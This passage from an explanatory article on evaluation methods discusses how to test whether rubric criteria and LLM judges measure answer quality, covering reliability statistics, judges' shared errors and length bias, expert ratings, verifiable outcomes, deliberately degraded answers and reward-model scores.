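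Adjusting scores for length is an imperfect solution, because longer answers are sometimes better. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had two models write concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, then used the change in score to adjust the results of ten models. The paper presents the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis, because it applied an estimate from two models to all ten. Asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

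### An error-free scorer with a reliability of 0.52

Internal consistency is also a poor guide to a grader's accuracy. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) showed this with answers for which the correct verdicts were known in advance. Zhu wrote ten checkable statements as criteria for each of 15 science questions, then built 210 short answers, each containing a random selection of the statements for its question. In place of a missing statement, an answer usually contained a distractor, a sentence that said something different about the same point. For example, a distractor in an answer about refrigerators claims that evaporation releases heat into the interior.

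Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which statements each answer contained. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Zhu measured internal consistency with the Kuder-Richardson coefficient for K pass/fail criteria:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − (sum of p_j × (1 − p_j)) / (variance of the totals))

Here p_j is the pass rate on criterion j. If the verdicts on different criteria are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum in the numerator and the coefficient is 0. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold verdicts, which contain no errors.

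The value is low because of how Zhu built the answers. An answer that contained one statement was only slightly more likely to contain another, with an average correlation of 0.098 between criteria. Ten criteria with that correlation give a coefficient of 0.52 even when the scoring is perfect. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only the spread in the share of criteria that answers met. At a spread of 0, every answer had a 50% chance of meeting each criterion, while at a spread of 0.8, this chance ranged from 10% to 90%.

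| Spread of the answers | KR-20 |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |

Errors had a smaller effect. At the widest spread, raising the error rate from 0% to 5% lowered the coefficient by only 0.04. A judge with a 20% error rate on widely spread answers had about the same coefficient (0.457) as a judge with a 10% error rate on a narrower set (0.451).

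The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 is partly luck. If Haiku had made the same number of errors at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470. Instead, its errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which made the verdicts within an answer more alike and raised the coefficient. Clustered grading errors can therefore make a rubric look more reliable.

Two other statistics that need no gold labels did no better, since both were lower for error-free verdicts than for Haiku's. With a pass mark of five criteria out of ten, Haiku's pass/fail decisions were right for 92.8% of answers. A dependability index from generalisability theory was 0.60 for Haiku and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts. The Livingston-Lewis estimate of classification accuracy was 0.81 for Haiku and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts.

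The gold labels were much more informative. Haiku passed 10.4% of the missing statements and failed only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. It made 85 errors on 130 criteria, and five criteria accounted for 25 of them. A developer could start by rewriting those five. The exact rates probably won't carry over to real rubrics, because the answers repeated the criteria word for word and only one model did the judging. Counting the 30 unusable outputs as wrong would raise the error rate to 18.3%.

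### Whether low reliability disqualifies a judge

Choi and colleagues conclude from their item response analysis that a judge whose marginal reliability is under 0.7 isn't fit for the job. Zhu objects that this measure depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of the estimation error is 0.25, reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.80. On a more uniform set of answers, with a quality variance of 0.25 and the same error variance, the same judge's reliability is 0.50.

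Lin found that the agreement coefficient among judges was 0.466 on six examination questions whose sources published at most a reference answer, compared with at least 0.94 on the other questions. Yet the judges disagreed by only 0.080 of full marks on average on those six, slightly less than on most of the other questions. The coefficient was low because the judges gave all the answers nearly the same mark.

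The best reply to Zhu is that marks can have a narrow spread because the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. Lin tested this by removing material from the rubrics while keeping the questions and answers the same. With the official answer but no criteria, the judges' agreement was 0.888. When the official answer was also removed, agreement fell to 0.628, and on typical questions the judges separated the answers only about two thirds as far as before. The answers hadn't changed, so the judges had become worse at distinguishing them.

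Choi and colleagues also compared seven judges on the same material, so differences between the judges can't come from the choice of answers. Zhu agrees about a similar comparison, but notes that clustered errors could still put the judges in the wrong order. A judge with much lower reliability than its rivals on the same answers is therefore suspect. A fixed threshold of 0.7 has no such justification, since even error-free scoring fell far below it in Zhu's study.

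### Mistakes that judges share

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Their main panel had five small open models, each with two prompts, choosing the better of two answers. With an average error correlation of 0.21, these ten judges were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

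*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 pairs, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

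For rubrics, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern. On all seven data sets with graded marks, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On essays by language learners, their average weighted kappa was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with people. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On 84 verdicts where Jev was confident and wrong, three language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The human raters had disagreed on most of these cases. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew but the written criteria left out.

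When judges share an error, the pass rate can fall among the best answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. If every judge on a panel is weaker than the model that wrote the answers, they may all reject the same excellent answer.

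Mixing model families does not reliably solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different families were still not independent when the judges used the same prompt. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by combining strong and weak judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

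### Consistent judges that are not valid

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study of this problem, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models comparing pairs of answers. It measured how consistently each model judged the same pairs on repeated runs and how much the order of the answers changed its choices. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, but also the largest position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time when an unbiased judge would choose it half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose the answer in one position about 63% of the time. A rubric grader that sees one answer at a time has no position bias, but it can favor long answers just as consistently.

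Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and choice, with correlations below 0.011 for every model, but they caution that this applies to one prompt and one measure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* instead added harmless padding to answers. Its measure of bias was 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for a stronger one. Padding is the better test of a grader because only the length changes.

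Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested a questionnaire that passed the usual internal checks but barely tracked behaviour. Twenty-five language models described their own behaviour by answering each of 300 items 30 times. The answers formed five scales with internal consistencies of at least 0.93, and the same scales appeared in separate halves of the data. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' actual behaviour, the average correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings was 0.09. Noise in the human ratings capped the possible correlations at between 0.55 and 0.78, so it cannot explain a result this close to zero.

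In the same study, language model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people. Much of this difference probably comes from noise in the human ratings rather than from a strong length bias shared by the judges. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, and correcting for that raises their correlation with word count to 0.44 / √0.31 = 0.79, close to the judges' 0.87.

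### Plotting criteria against an outside measure

The remedy is to replace the rest score in the plot with an outside measure of quality. In the example with seven criteria, suppose experts sort the answers by accuracy without seeing the rubric or its verdicts. The pass rate on the accuracy criterion rises from 10% among inaccurate answers to 90% among accurate ones, while the pass rate on each of the six length criteria is 50% in both groups.

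Length and quality are often related, which makes the plot harder to read. Suppose that 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are accurate. The pass rate on each length criterion then rises from 34% among inaccurate answers to 66% among accurate ones, so each criterion appears to track accuracy. Separate plots for long and short answers show that the criteria track only length. Long answers pass each criterion 90% of the time whether or not they are accurate, so these criteria will stop being useful once a model has learned to write at length.

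Outside evidence comes in two forms. Gold verdicts on a criterion, like Zhu's, show whether the grader applies it correctly, while quality ratings of whole answers show whether answers that meet the criterion tend to be better.

The plot needs as many answers per group as the rest-score version. With 200 rated answers in three groups, it would reliably detect a drop in pass rate of about 20 percentage points.

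### Expert ratings and their errors

Experts can judge almost any kind of answer, but their ratings contain errors. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) studied 15 trained raters who had scored news summaries from 1 to 7. When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the dimension. Some raters were consistently harsh or lenient, and one used mostly the middle of the scale.

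Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected for these habits with a many-facet Rasch model, which changed the ranking of the summarising systems. T5 had the highest average marks among the language models, but after correction two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The correction is uncertain because they fitted a separate Rasch model to each system's summaries, so the resulting scales may not be fully comparable. Most raters had also marked all 19 systems' summaries of an article, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's marks. They call the study a proof of concept.

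Random errors in quality ratings make a real fall in a criterion's pass rate look smaller. Suppose the true pass rates are 10%, 70% and 30% for weak, middling and excellent answers, and the three kinds are equally common. If raters put 70% of answers at the right level and split the rest evenly between the other two, the observed rates are 22%, 55% and 33%. The drop from middling to excellent answers shrinks from 40 points to 22, and the number of answers needed per group to detect it rises from about 16 to 60. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this problem, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for answers that look thorough.

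Raters may also lack the information they need. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between a simulated customer and an AI agent. The three agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and two language model judges reproduced their satisfaction ratings closely. But the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Satisfaction therefore gave no information about success. A judge that could see the agent's actions and the customer's goal did better. In a larger sample with a failure rate of 40.2%, only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed.

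### Outcomes that a program can verify

For many tasks, a program can check the result. The customer-service benchmark in *GAUGE* compares the shop's or airline's database with the state it should be in after the conversation. This measure doesn't depend on how polite or thorough an answer sounds, so it is a good way to test criteria that might reward appearance.

A pass/fail outcome covers only what the program checks. An agent could process a refund correctly but reveal another customer's address, and the database would look the same as after a perfect conversation. The outcome also gives only two groups, so it can't show whether a criterion's pass rate rises and then falls as quality increases. Averaging an agent's results over many tasks gives more levels, but then the plot shows whether better agents pass a criterion more often, not whether better answers do.

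A program can't look up the outcome of most medical advice. A swollen lip may get better after bad advice, and nobody may ever report what happened.

### Answers made worse in known steps

A developer can also start with a good answer and damage it, so that the order of quality is known without ratings. Here are three steps of damage to the excellent answer about lisinopril, with the verdicts a careful grader would give:

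| Version | Says when to seek emergency care | Names the tablet | Lists several causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds insect bites and dental infection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also calls the tablet an unlikely cause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Also drops the emergency advice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two criteria work as intended, but the criterion for listing causes changes from fail to pass when the answer gets worse. One answer is weak evidence, but the same pattern across many answers to similar questions would be strong evidence against that criterion.

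If the developer damages answers only by deleting sentences, the damaged answers are all shorter, and the six length criteria from the first example would pass the test easily. Replacing true statements with false ones of the same length, as in Zhu's distractors, avoids this.

It is also hard to damage one feature at a time. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) describes student essays to which a language model added one kind of error, with instructions to change nothing else. In one example, the grammar errors turn "Three tours will be given" into "Three tour will be give". Enough errors like that make an essay harder to follow, so a lower mark for clarity could be correct. A person should therefore read some of the damaged answers.

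Different kinds of damage can also have very different effects on scores. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged passages by five famous authors and had a language model score them out of 10. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 for simplifying the structure and 5.6 for all the changes together. A small drop might mean that the judge is insensitive to vocabulary or that the change did little harm, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores. The model also recognised some of the originals, so fame may have raised their scores.

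Deliberately making a system worse and seeing whether its ratings fall is still a good basic check. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani and colleagues degraded an agent by changing settings such as its limit on steps. Its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction ratings barely moved. One conversation that stopped mid-task got the highest human rating of any degraded version.

Deliberately damaging answers may not reproduce the mistakes that models really make, and it can't produce an answer better than the original. A test based on damaged answers would therefore miss a criterion that penalises insights absent from all the original answers.

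### A reward model with one continuous score

Many developers train with a reward model that gives each answer a single number. There are no other criteria from which to calculate a rest score, so an outside measure is the only way to make the plot. The developer groups answers by the outside rating and plots the average reward. Suppose each of three groups has 100 answers, the average rewards are 2.1, 3.4 and 3.0, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.2. For the drop between the last two groups,

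z = (3.4 − 3.0) / √(1.2²/100 + 1.2²/100) = 2.4

which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable across prompts, and the comparison should again stay within each prompt.

The average can also hide a problem among the highest rewards. If a developer keeps only answers with a reward above 5, the share of each group's answers that score above 5 matters more than the group's average. Plotting that share at several cut-offs treats each cut-off as a pass/fail criterion.

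Whole-number ratings from language models add a further difficulty because they bunch near the top of the scale, as Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and an equal one in another 42.5%. With so many ties, a plot can look flat even if the model can partly tell the answers apart. To reduce ties, they average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, probabilities of 60% for a rating of 8 and 40% for a 9 give a score of 8.4. This makes the plot more sensitive, but if the judge is biased toward long answers, the finer scores only rank answers more precisely by length.

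### An order for the tests

The cheap tests should come first, but no criterion should be removed on internal evidence alone.

1. Recode pitfalls so that 1 is always the good outcome.
2. Set aside criteria that every answer passes or every answer fails. They can't be tested on these answers, though they may still be important.
3. Have people check a sample of the grader's verdicts on each remaining criterion. Count false passes and false fails separately, and fix the grader's instructions where needed.
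4. Calculate the scalability coefficients, and read the answers behind any low or negative values.
5. Plot each criterion's pass rate against the rest score.
6. Compare groups of answers that might receive different treatment, such as long and short ones.
7. Plot every criterion against at least one outside measure.

The last step has to include criteria that raised no concern earlier. In the length example, steps 4 and 5 would flag the accuracy criterion, and only step 7 would show that the other six are unrelated to accuracy. If experts can rate only a few answers, evaluators can use a small trusted set to estimate accuracy and look for shared mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues advise for panels of judges.

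### What to do with a flagged criterion

A criterion is worth rewriting if it rewards a sign of quality instead of the quality itself. For example, "Lists several possible causes" could become "Mentions other causes only if they would change what the user should do". *NoeVera* (2026), a paper on AI systems for research, reports an audit that found six rubric items rewarding the use of a tool when they should have rewarded correct use of the evidence. The auditors removed those items, but they could also reasonably have rewritten them to reward correct use of the evidence.

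A criterion that contains several requirements, such as "names the tablet and says to stop taking it", should be split, with the original points divided among the new criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. The new criteria may not be locally independent, so a high H between them is weak evidence that both are good.

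A criterion belongs on another scale if the outside measure shows that it is valid but its H with the other criteria is near zero. In the length example, the accuracy criterion belongs on its own scale, ideally with a few more accuracy criteria, because one verdict is a noisy measure. The developer can then report two scores or combine them with openly chosen weights.

A criterion should remain a hard requirement if failing it is unacceptable however good the rest of the answer is. Nearly every answer may avoid telling the user to keep taking the tablet, so that criterion will have an unstable H and contribute almost nothing to the ranking. Any answer that fails it should still score zero, with the criterion left out of the sum, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for dangerous advice.

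The developer can drop a criterion if it has no relation to any outside measure and nobody can explain why it matters. After any of these changes, the developer should rerun the tests on new answers, since a revised criterion may look good on the old ones only because someone wrote it to fit them.
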